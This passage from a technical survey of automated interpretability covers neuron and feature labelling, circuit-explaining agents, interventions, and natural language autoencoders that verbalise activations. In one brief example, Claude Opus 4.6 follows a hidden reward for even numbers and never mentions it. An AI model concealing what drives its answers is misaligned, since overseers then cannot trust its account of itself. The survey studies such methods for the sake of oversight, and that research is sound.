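Claude's correct descriptions of the indirect-object heads might come from its memory of the published analysis, but Haklay and colleagues found few signs of this. Most of the descriptions didn't use the analysis's terms, although one from the single-pass system called the head a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the analysis perfectly, even though Claude could recite it. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit, so both models had seen the answers.

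Even a model that hasn't memorised a particular paper can take a shortcut by guessing the answer. When the researchers asked Claude about the box task, it said it did not recognise the circuit, but then guessed roughly the procedure that the published analysis describes. A model that has read a lot of interpretability research can do this because there are only so many sensible ways to find out what is in a box.

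To find out how much Claude relied on its experiments, the researchers corrupted the results before showing them to it:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude saw the real measurements at α = 0 and only a shuffled version at α = 1, where the high probability that belonged to "Mary" might appear beside "table". If Claude were only reciting the paper, its accuracy should have stayed high at every level of noise. Accuracy fell substantially for both the agent and the single pass once α passed about 0.7, so memory alone can't account for the results.

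The flat stretch before the drop is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At α = 0.6, Claude would see 0.36 for "Mary" and 0.54 for a random word. The random word would change from one prompt to the next while the right name kept appearing, so a careful reader could still find the pattern. Claude could also have filled the gaps from memory. Haklay and colleagues accept that either is possible.

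Even the fall at high noise is limited evidence of independent reasoning, because the agent was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results. A model that remembered the circuit might follow this instruction when the results made no sense, yet still use its memory to choose between interpretations when they did. The noise test can show that the evidence affects Claude's answer, but not that Claude would have reached the same answer without having read the paper.

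### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change what the model predicts. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to, called KQ, and another that determines what it writes, called OV. For every pair of heads in a circuit, the researchers swapped the KQ weights and the OV weights separately. They then measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved, using 40 examples of the task. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average of the two effects:

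dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂))

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Two heads with interchangeable weights therefore have a distance of about zero.

The researchers next judged each grouping as a whole by its *silhouette score*. A head scores close to 1 if it is much nearer to the other heads in its own group than to any other group, about 0 if it lies on the border between groups, and below 0 if it is nearer to another group. A grouping's score is the average over its heads. The researchers compared random groupings, the published ones, and those produced by the two AI systems.

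| Task | Random | Experts | Agent, mean (best) | Single pass, mean (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

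The experts' groupings beat the random ones on every task, so the score seems to measure something real. On average, the AI groupings were better than random and usually worse than the experts'. A few individual AI groupings scored higher than the experts', most clearly on acronyms, but those were the best of fifteen attempts on a circuit of only eight heads. In four of the five tasks, AI groupings that agreed more with the experts also tended to score higher, but in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship.

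When nobody has published the correct grouping, Anna could use the score to choose the most coherent of several candidates. The score would not help her judge the descriptions that come with them. If an agent grouped the three name movers together but called them "human recipient identifiers", the grouping would get the same score as it would under the correct name.

### Circuits with no published answer to remember

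A benchmark can avoid much of the memory problem by using circuits that nobody has written papers about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers from an earlier project. That project used software to turn short programs into transformers whose parts carry out the programs' steps. The resulting weights look unnatural, so the project trained new models with more natural weights that keep the same steps in the same places. Khan and colleagues traced 163 components back to the programs and described each one. They left out the indirect-object task because the agents might remember it.

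One of the models takes a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a", it should output 0, ½ and ⅓. A component in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

The agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis about its role, and designs an intervention to test it. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, for up to three rounds per component. At the end, it assigns each component to one of five types of role, describes it in words, and says what the whole model does. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. On a sample of ten tasks, their combined grades agreed well with those of two human graders.

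| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right type of role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right task for the whole model | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Soundness of test plans (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The scores for the type of role are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always chose the most common type would be right 44% of the time. The scores for description quality are more informative. A partly correct description earned half marks, and even the best agents averaged less than 0.6.

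The agents were better at proposing hypotheses than at testing them. For 17 components, human raters scored from 0 to 2 how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations. HyVE averaged 1.94 with GPT-5.4, Claude or Gemini. The plans for testing those hypotheses scored lower, as the table shows. GPT-5.4 made the best plans, but its code failed about half the time. Claude's code nearly always ran, though it tested weaker plans.

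In one example, a model had to flag words like "free" and "offer" as spam. The agent guessed that a component combined information from earlier words to detect spam patterns. It planned to disturb the component at the spam words and see whether the model did worse. But the model would also do worse if the component recognised each spam word by itself, which is what it actually did. The test could therefore confirm that the component mattered, but not that it used earlier words. A reader who saw only the agent's conclusion and the words "validated by intervention" could easily be misled.

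Testing still helped. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Gemini identified the task of 69% of the models, down from 83%, and Claude 65%, down from 75%. GPT-5.4 and Qwen dropped by only 3 points and 1 point. Haklay and colleagues saw no clear gain in their study, but the results are compatible because their single-pass system still received the results of interventions, although it couldn't choose them, whereas Khan and colleagues took the interventions away. Together the two studies suggest that explainers benefit from evidence about causes, but it is less certain that they benefit from choosing the experiments themselves.

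### Revising labels and rediscovering neurons

People often don't know which part of a model to examine. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) combines an agent that searches for relevant features with one that explains them. The searching agent compares groups of prompts, such as texts in Spanish and texts in other languages, to find features that are more active on one group than on the rest. The explaining agent writes several possible labels for a feature, tests them on invented texts that should and shouldn't activate it, and revises the labels that do badly.

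The researchers checked the search against a manual analysis. The makers of a small model trained on Python code had spent about one researcher-day identifying four neurons that help it close quotation marks correctly. The searching agent found two of the four in under two minutes. It missed another because that neuron responds to both single and double quotes, and the search looks only for neurons that distinguish between categories. The researchers had also decided where the agent should look by giving it 100 prompts for each of 16 kinds of Python code, including single-quoted and double-quoted strings.

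No answer key existed for the features of the larger models studied, which were from Google's Gemma 2 family, so the researchers compared each feature's initial label with up to four revised versions on seven measures. Most of these measures concern how well a label separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. A revised label ranked best for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

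Marin-Llobet and Ferrando interpret this as a consistent improvement, but the comparison favours revision. With one original label and four revised ones, a revised label would score highest 80% of the time by chance if all five were equally good. That figure would be lower if the revised labels were nearly identical, because their scores would tend to rise and fall together. The revisions may therefore have improved the labels, but these percentages don't establish it. The agent also used its results on the same seven measures to decide what to revise. A fairer test would compare the original with a single revised label, on measures the agent had not used.

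Some individual cases are more persuasive than the percentages. One feature's original label was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting, but the texts that activated it were in informal French. All four revised labels mentioned this. Anyone who can recognise French can check the correction, so it is much easier to trust than a claim about an abstract feature. The revisions cost only about 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o mini, but that was 34 times the cost of writing one label.

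### What a right answer proves

When an explainer gives the known answer, Anna has evidence that it will be right about similar components, provided it had no easier way to find the answer. Some tasks do allow an easier way. Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general programming agent, on 31 of their tasks, using the same Claude model as HyVE. It identified what the models did as often as HyVE, in 76.7% of cases. But it intervened on the model in only 15 tasks. In 12 others it only observed the model's activity, and in the remaining 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A right answer obtained that way is no evidence that the agent can explain a model's internal workings.

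A good score on one benchmark may also fail to carry over to another kind of model. Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Human graders judged ten descriptions from each agent. Claude got 8 right and 2 partly right, and GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the small models, got 1 right and 7 wrong. Its descriptions often treated signals that merely accompanied the right answer as causes of it. The test covered only one circuit with ten components, but Anna would have chosen badly here if she had picked her explainer by its score on the small models.

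None of these experiments tested whether people could use the explanations. People wrote the answer keys, and some compared the explanations with them, but they already knew the right answers. An explainer with a perfect score would give Anna a description as good as the one in the key, but she might be no more able to use it than she was to use the label for head 9.9.

The model that calculates fractions could serve as a test. Suppose it reads "c, x, a", and someone replaces the first component's output at "c" with its output at an "x". If Anna understands how the two components work together, she will realise that the second one now averages as if the sequence were "x, x, a", and predict 1, 1 and ⅔ instead of 0, ½ and ⅓. HyVE could get a perfect score for both components even if Anna couldn't make this prediction.

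## Prediction and intervention experiments: explanations tested against the model

Researchers don't know the correct labels for most parts of a large model, so they have to test proposed labels against the model itself. They can check whether a label predicts when a component will be active, or change the component's activity and see whether the model's output changes as the label implies.

### Predicting when a neuron is active

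The OpenAI team that had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL also devised a way to score the labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a label.
2. A *simulator*, also GPT-4, receives the label and a passage of text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token.
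3. Ordinary software records the neuron's real activations on that passage and calculates how well the predictions match them.

Suppose the label is "days of the week" and the passage is "We meet on Wednesday evening". With invented numbers, the result might be:

| | We | meet | on | Wednesday | evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation (a) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Predicted activation (s) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

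The score is the correlation between the two rows, where ā and s̄ are their averages, here 2 and 3:

score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²) = 55 / √(46 × 80) ≈ 0.91

A score of 1 would mean that the rows rise and fall exactly together. The simulator's prediction for "evening" was wrong, but this lowered the label's score only slightly because the prediction for the one strong activation was right. If the passage had contained "Thursday" and the neuron had stayed at 0 on it, the same predictions would have scored −0.10.

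OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports labels for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than people's. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average score in layer 10 was 0.147, and scores fell sharply for larger subject models.

Bills and colleagues got much better scores by looking for directions that were easy to explain than by explaining single neurons. They labelled a random direction, adjusted it to fit the simulator's predictions, wrote a new label and repeated the process. The directions they found in layer 10 had an average score of 0.718. This supports the idea that neurons are the wrong unit to explain, although a search for directions that are easy to label may find some that the model hardly uses.

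### What the score misses

A label can predict a neuron's activity even if it names something that only accompanies the cause. Suppose a neuron responds to capital letters in the middle of a sentence, and GPT-4 labels it "people's names". The label will score well on newspaper articles, where the two usually appear together, and badly on text messages that leave names in lower case. OpenAI acknowledges that even high-scoring labels may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because they only describe a correlation.

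The score also doesn't measure how the neuron affects the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might lead the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would get the same score in either case.

Labels can also be too broad. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, describes a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers every case where the feature is active, but also many where it isn't. It can still get a high correlation, because the scoring penalises labels less for including too much than for leaving cases out.

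In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of error in 300 of the GPT-4 labels that had scored at least 0.8. To find *false positives*, where the label wrongly predicts activity, they had GPT-3.5 list words that fit the label and put each into a sentence. To find *false negatives*, where the neuron is active on something the label doesn't cover, they searched a large collection of text for anything that activated the neuron. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

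The neurons were active on only 64% of the examples that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was active on "Philadelphia". These labels were in the top 0.6% by OpenAI's score, and within this group, labels with higher scores didn't do better on the new test.

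Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can score so well. OpenAI's score used ten passages per neuron, five that activated it most strongly and five chosen at random. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label loses points only if "2001" turns up in one of the random passages. If a fraction n of all passages contain it, the chance of this is

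1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the mistake will go unnoticed about 99.5% of the time, even though half of what the label covers is wrong. Deliberately testing the label on sentences that include 2001 would expose the mistake immediately.

The labels' vague wording is part of the problem. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", and a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include mozzarella. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language might work better. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) later developed structured labels that were as accurate as ordinary English but shorter and more consistent. Readers can more easily tell what such a label covers, but it may still describe something that only occurs alongside the real cause.

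### Cheaper scores for millions of features

Predicting an activation for every token takes too much compute for a dictionary with millions of features, so Paulo and colleagues used easier tasks. In *detection*, a language model uses the label to judge which of several passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some words in each passage are marked, and the language model judges whether they are the words that activate the feature. Another method, which takes even less compute, uses a small model to measure how similar each passage is in meaning to the label.

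The researchers also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted passages of text. They then measured how closely each score's ranking of the labels agreed with the human ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600–18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Similarity of meaning | about $50 | 0.32 |

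Fuzzing scores therefore matched human judgments more closely than the original method's scores did, and cost far less to produce. But a label that identifies the right word and ignores its context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

Even at these prices, fuzzing a million labels would cost about $6,800, more than thirty times the $200 that Paulo and colleagues estimate for writing them. Checking a label is simpler than writing one, but each check needs many examples. The people in the comparison also judged whether labels fitted the passages, so their agreement is not evidence that fuzzing can identify causes.

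### Scores from models that have learned nothing

A randomly initialised model has not been trained, so it has learned nothing. If its features scored well, a good score alone could not be evidence that a feature reflects something a model learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with random weights. An explainer labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing and detection.

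In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models', and the gap narrowed as the models grew. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model meaningless input, replacing each token's usual list of numbers with fresh random numbers every time the token occurred. Scores then fell to about the level of guessing, so the pipeline does not give high scores to everything.

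Tokens explain much of the difference. An untrained model usually represents a word by the same numbers each time it reads it, and random weights preserve enough of this pattern for an autoencoder to find. One feature in an untrained model was active on "trainers" in a sentence about a tennis club, in another about medical simulators and in an advertisement for Asics shoes. The explainer's label began with "nouns denoting people who train others", which is wrong for the shoes. The label "the word 'trainers'" would have been correct and predicted the activity well.

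A high score can therefore be evidence that a label correctly describes *when* a feature is active, while giving little information about what the model has learned. Even a high average score across a dictionary's labels doesn't show that the dictionary describes learned computation. To test that, a researcher would need to compare it with a dictionary from a version of the same model with random weights, and look separately at features that respond to many different words with a common meaning.

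Sparse autoencoders may still find something of interest in trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim otherwise. In later layers of the trained models, features tended to respond to a wider variety of words, and some of these features also had labels that scored well. The random models' features mostly responded to one word or a few, a difference that is hidden by an average over all features.

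Labels can score almost as well when the autoencoder is partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained models but kept the autoencoder's feature directions close to random starting points. The labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. The directions could still move by up to about 37 degrees during training, so they were not completely random. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

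### Changing a neuron or feature

Bills and colleagues had a stricter test than correlation, but it cost too much to use widely. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how far its output changed. For comparison, they replaced the activations with the neuron's average:

score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with average activation)

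A score of 1 means the predictions can replace the neuron without affecting the output, and 0 means they are no better than a constant. This test gives more weight to activations that matter to the output. But it can still pass the label "people's names" for the neuron that responds to capital letters, if all the names in the test passages are capitalized.

Huang and colleagues tested causation more directly. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer "2024". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They ran experiments like this on sets of neurons whose labels were about numbers, verbs, times and places.

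On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. The swaps worked far better when Huang and colleagues chose the same number of neurons by measuring which ones responded to the relevant words, so choosing by label had missed more useful neurons. The fact that models spread concepts over many neurons therefore doesn't fully explain the labels' poor results, although the researchers found no task in which changing one neuron was enough.

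Paulo and colleagues looked for labels that describe a feature's effect on the model's output. The text that activated one feature had no simple description, but strengthening the feature made the model write words associated with reputation. To test labels automatically, they had the subject model write one continuation normally and another with the feature strengthened. A second model then measured how much more likely the proposed label was given the altered continuation than given the normal one. The researchers compared interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make any model repeat the same words, which is easy to describe.

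Real features scored higher than random ones on this test, and the explainer's labels scored higher than random labels. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on the test. A low prediction score may therefore mean that a feature is easier to describe by its effects, and Anna could lose useful features if she discarded every feature with a low prediction score.

### From Austin to Sacramento

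In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas (Austin) and used an intervention to test an intermediate step in the model's reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses this case to illustrate a good test of an explanation.

The researchers drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features contributed to which others on the way to the answer. It showed a feature for "Texas" becoming active before the model produced "Austin", which suggested that the model identified the state and then its capital. The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" feature and put one for "California" in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

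When the "Texas" feature was replaced, the model gave the answer that the explanation predicted. This is much more specific evidence than showing that the model gets worse when a feature is disturbed. If the "Texas" feature had merely accompanied the answer "Austin", replacing it should have left the answer unchanged. If it had mattered in some unrelated way, the model might have produced nonsense.

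A false explanation could still pass. The "California" feature might only make the word "Sacramento" more likely, without representing the state. Someone could distinguish the two explanations by making the same replacement but asking for the *largest city* in the state containing Dallas. A feature for the state should then lead to "Los Angeles", while a feature for the word should still favour "Sacramento".

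### Features of a substitute model

The features for Texas and California came from a *cross-layer transcoder*, a substitute for Claude that the researchers needed to draw the graph. They had trained it to imitate Claude, and people can inspect its individual parts. The graph therefore describes the substitute directly, and Claude only as far as the two work alike. Imitating Claude's outputs doesn't guarantee that they do, because different mechanisms can give the same answers. Šekrst and Geld compare the substitute to a laboratory animal that biologists study to learn about another species.

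Šekrst and Geld conclude that the intervention reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Although the features came from the substitute, the answer "Sacramento" came from Claude itself. If the substitute had included a step through "Texas" with no counterpart in Claude, replacing that step would probably not have made Claude answer "Sacramento".

It is still unclear how Claude normally gets from Dallas to Austin. It may also have learned a direct association between the two cities, which a strong intervention towards California could override. Repeating the experiment with weaker interventions, and suppressing the "Texas" feature without replacing it, would help show how much the answer depends on that feature. The experiment is good evidence that Claude has an internal state that can lead it to name a particular US state's capital, but weaker evidence that the graph includes every important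 step.

Korznikov and colleagues found that an intervention can also succeed with nearly random directions. They tried to make a model place Paris in Japan, while still giving French as the language spoken in Paris, by transferring some of the feature values for "Tokyo" to "Paris". Autoencoders with directions kept close to random scored 0.73, and normal ones scored 0.72. Autoencoders with completely random, fixed directions scored about 0.6.

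These results don't apply directly to the Dallas experiment, because Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders. The procedures also differed. In the Paris test, a training process searched for whichever combination of features produced the desired edit, without using the features' labels. Lindsey and colleagues chose features by their apparent meaning, and that meaning implied a particular answer. An intervention is better evidence for a label when researchers use the label both to choose what to change and to predict the result.

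### How a false explanation passes

The two kinds of test let through different mistakes:

| False explanation | How it passes a prediction test | How it passes an intervention test |
|---|---|---|
| "People's names" for a neuron that responds to capital letters | All the names in the sample have capitals | All the names in the swapped sentences have capitals |
| "2000 and 2001" for a neuron that responds only to 2000 | "2001" is rare in the sample | Nobody tries a swap involving 2001 |
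| "Counts sentences" for a neuron that makes the next word start with a capital | It predicts activity on full stops, which is correct | The model's counting happens to change as predicted |
| "California" for a feature that promotes the word "Sacramento" | The feature is active mainly in texts about California | Every question asks for a capital |

The neuron active on full stops is the clearest example of intervention's advantage. A prediction test checks predictions of when the neuron activates, not of what it does, so an explanation that names the right trigger can pass even if it is wrong about the neuron's role. To pass an intervention test, the explanation must also predict how the output changes, and a false one is unlikely to do that by luck if the prediction is specific.

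For the other mistakes, the choice of cases matters at least as much as the kind of test. Huang and colleagues found many false positives without any intervention, by choosing sentences that ordinary samples rarely contain. Prediction is also the more natural test for a claim about when a feature is active, because turning the feature on artificially bypasses whatever normally activates it.

### Automating the choice of test

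Šekrst and Geld argue that intervention is sound in theory but doesn't scale, because drawing an attribution graph takes a lot of human work for every prompt. Software can already do some of this work. Paulo and colleagues' scoring method runs interventions automatically, and in 2026 both HyVE and the agent that studied head 9.9 chose which interventions to run. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent writes its own prompts, but these test when a feature is active, not what it causes.

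The difficult part to automate is choosing a test that a plausible but false label would fail. Such a label could have passed HyVE's planned test for the spam detector.

Anna could make such a plan less likely by asking the explainer to name the best alternative to its label and write down, before the intervention, what each predicts. She could then read the model's answer herself, without relying on the explainer's interpretation. But she would still depend on the explainer to think of the right alternative, unless she knew enough about the model to suggest one.

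## Reconstruction experiments: internal states translated into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a verbalizer with a model that turns its English descriptions back into activations. Software then measures how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. This test needs no hand-picked cases and works for any activation, including those nobody has studied. Researchers disagree about how much a close match reveals about whether the description is true.

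### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the subject model. One becomes the *verbalizer*, which reads a fixed prompt asking for four or five snippets of text that describe an activation. The researchers insert the activation into the prompt where the numbers for one word would normally go. The other becomes the *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and outputs a list of numbers as long as the activation.

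Training tries to make the two lists match. If h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, the loss is

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

To calculate the part after "average of", software subtracts one list from the other, squares each difference and adds up the squares. The researchers first scale every activation to a length of 1, so only its direction matters. They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

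FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always outputting the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

An ordinary copy of the model has not been trained to read an activation in place of a word, so it responds with nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut off passages of text at random places and asked Claude what information a language model would use to predict the next words, focusing on what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. One passage about arrests at a Korean royal court broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's summary included the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty.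 The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude had read the passages but not seen any activations, so its summaries were guesses about what a model would be thinking. The verbalizer learned from these guesses to write as though it were reporting thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

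The next stage uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, the reconstructor turns each back into numbers, and the descriptions with the smallest errors get the highest reward. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. By the end of training, the NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

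Nothing in the loss requires readable English. In some early runs without the Claude summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising, because the reconstructor could use text that people couldn't. To prevent this, the researchers added a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Šekrst and Geld explain that it compares the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token with the ones it had before reinforcement learning. In simplified form:

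reward = −‖h − AR(z)‖² − β × KL(verbalizer now ‖ verbalizer at the start)

The number β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style of the Claude summaries, so the text stays fluent whether or not it is true.

Training and running a verbalizer both take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The trained verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

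### What the descriptions contain

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions became more informative as well as easier to reconstruct from. They built five tests around information they expected an activation to contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation hints at it, and had another model look for that information in the descriptions. Scores rose during training of the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, such as the increase from 83% to 86% on the classification test for the Opus 4.6 NLA.

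The Opus NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training but did best on four of the five tests. The subject models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but this result is a reason not to choose between NLAs for different models by FVE alone.

The researchers also tested whether the verbalizer encoded information in the exact wording or order of its snippets. If it did, rewriting or reordering them should ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling the snippets and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly. The descriptions mostly agreed with the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the same activations, but agreement was hard to measure because the descriptions were often more specific than the features.

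Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given only the original text would probably do well on all five tests. Their results are evidence that the verbalizer extracts information from activations, but not that the information was unavailable to someone with the text.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The verbalizer's description of the carrot couplet mentioned a rabbit before Claude had written its second line. But anyone who reads "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and looks for a rhyme might think of a rabbit too. To find out whether the description had picked up something that Claude was using, the researchers edited it:

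1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description.
2. The reconstructor turned both the original and the edited version into activations.
3. They subtracted the first activation from the second, which gave a direction, Δ, that represented the edit.
4. They added this direction to Claude's real activation at the end of the first line and let Claude continue.

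The formula for the last step is

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the second line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The change worked only about half the time. Some of the resulting lines made little sense, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing Claude's entire activation with the reconstruction of the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The researchers suggest that in Opus the plan may matter most at another layer or may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

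The edited description contained both of the new endings, "mouse" and "house", so the added direction might have made those words more likely in general without changing any plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this with a second edit that did not name the expected answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model, contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's description and added the resulting direction at a single token of the prompt. Claude gave odd numbers more often than after a random change.

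This is better evidence than the mouse example, because a general preference for the word "penalized" would not produce odd numbers. But Claude's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the version of Claude that Anthropic offers to outside developers.

### Confabulated details

The white jacket that the verbalizer invented for the couplet was a typical error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Haiku 4.5 judge every claim in the descriptions that could be checked against the text. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer identified the subject but also referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the text did not mention.

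They then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false one. False claims can evidently help the reconstructor, since a description that names the wrong king of the right dynasty still points towards Korean history.

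These were averages over many texts, and the results for single texts were noisy, so Anna could not delete a sentence from a description and tell from the change in error whether the sentence was true.

The researchers also ran the verbalizer on each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims which recurred were more likely to be true. They recommend giving more weight to recurring themes than to single details. This is sensible, but the ten descriptions are far from independent because they come from one verbalizer describing neighbouring activations, so a consistent misreading would also recur.

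The rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs stayed about the same during training, even though deleting true claims did more harm. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the rate rose when they trained NLAs by the same recipe on three smaller open models. They had another language model split each description into separate claims and compare them with the source text. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models.

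In one example, the source gives Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis and, a few words later, as Tracy Ellzell. Both names are wrong, but the description contains the right kind of fact, and "Ellzell" resembles "Grizzell".

The percentages may somewhat exaggerate the problem, because a correct claim about what the model was about to write could count as unsupported if the source neither states nor implies it. Still, a language model given only a description from one of these four NLAs could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. A description can therefore reliably indicate which text the model was reading even when most of its claims are unsupported.

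### Identifying a state and explaining it

Anthropic introduced NLAs to the public as a method that "does speak for itself". Šekrst and Geld object that the reconstruction score rewards a description for identifying an activation rather than explaining it. Similarly, a witness can describe a man well enough for police to pick him out of a line-up and still be wrong about what he did.

Their main example is a description with two clauses. The first lists typical words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and so identifies it. The second explains the state's role, which is to make the model break bad news gently. Suppose that the first clause already gives the reconstructor everything it can use. Three versions of the description then get the same score, although someone who changed the state in the model could tell them apart:

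| Second clause | Reconstruction score | What should happen if someone suppresses the state |
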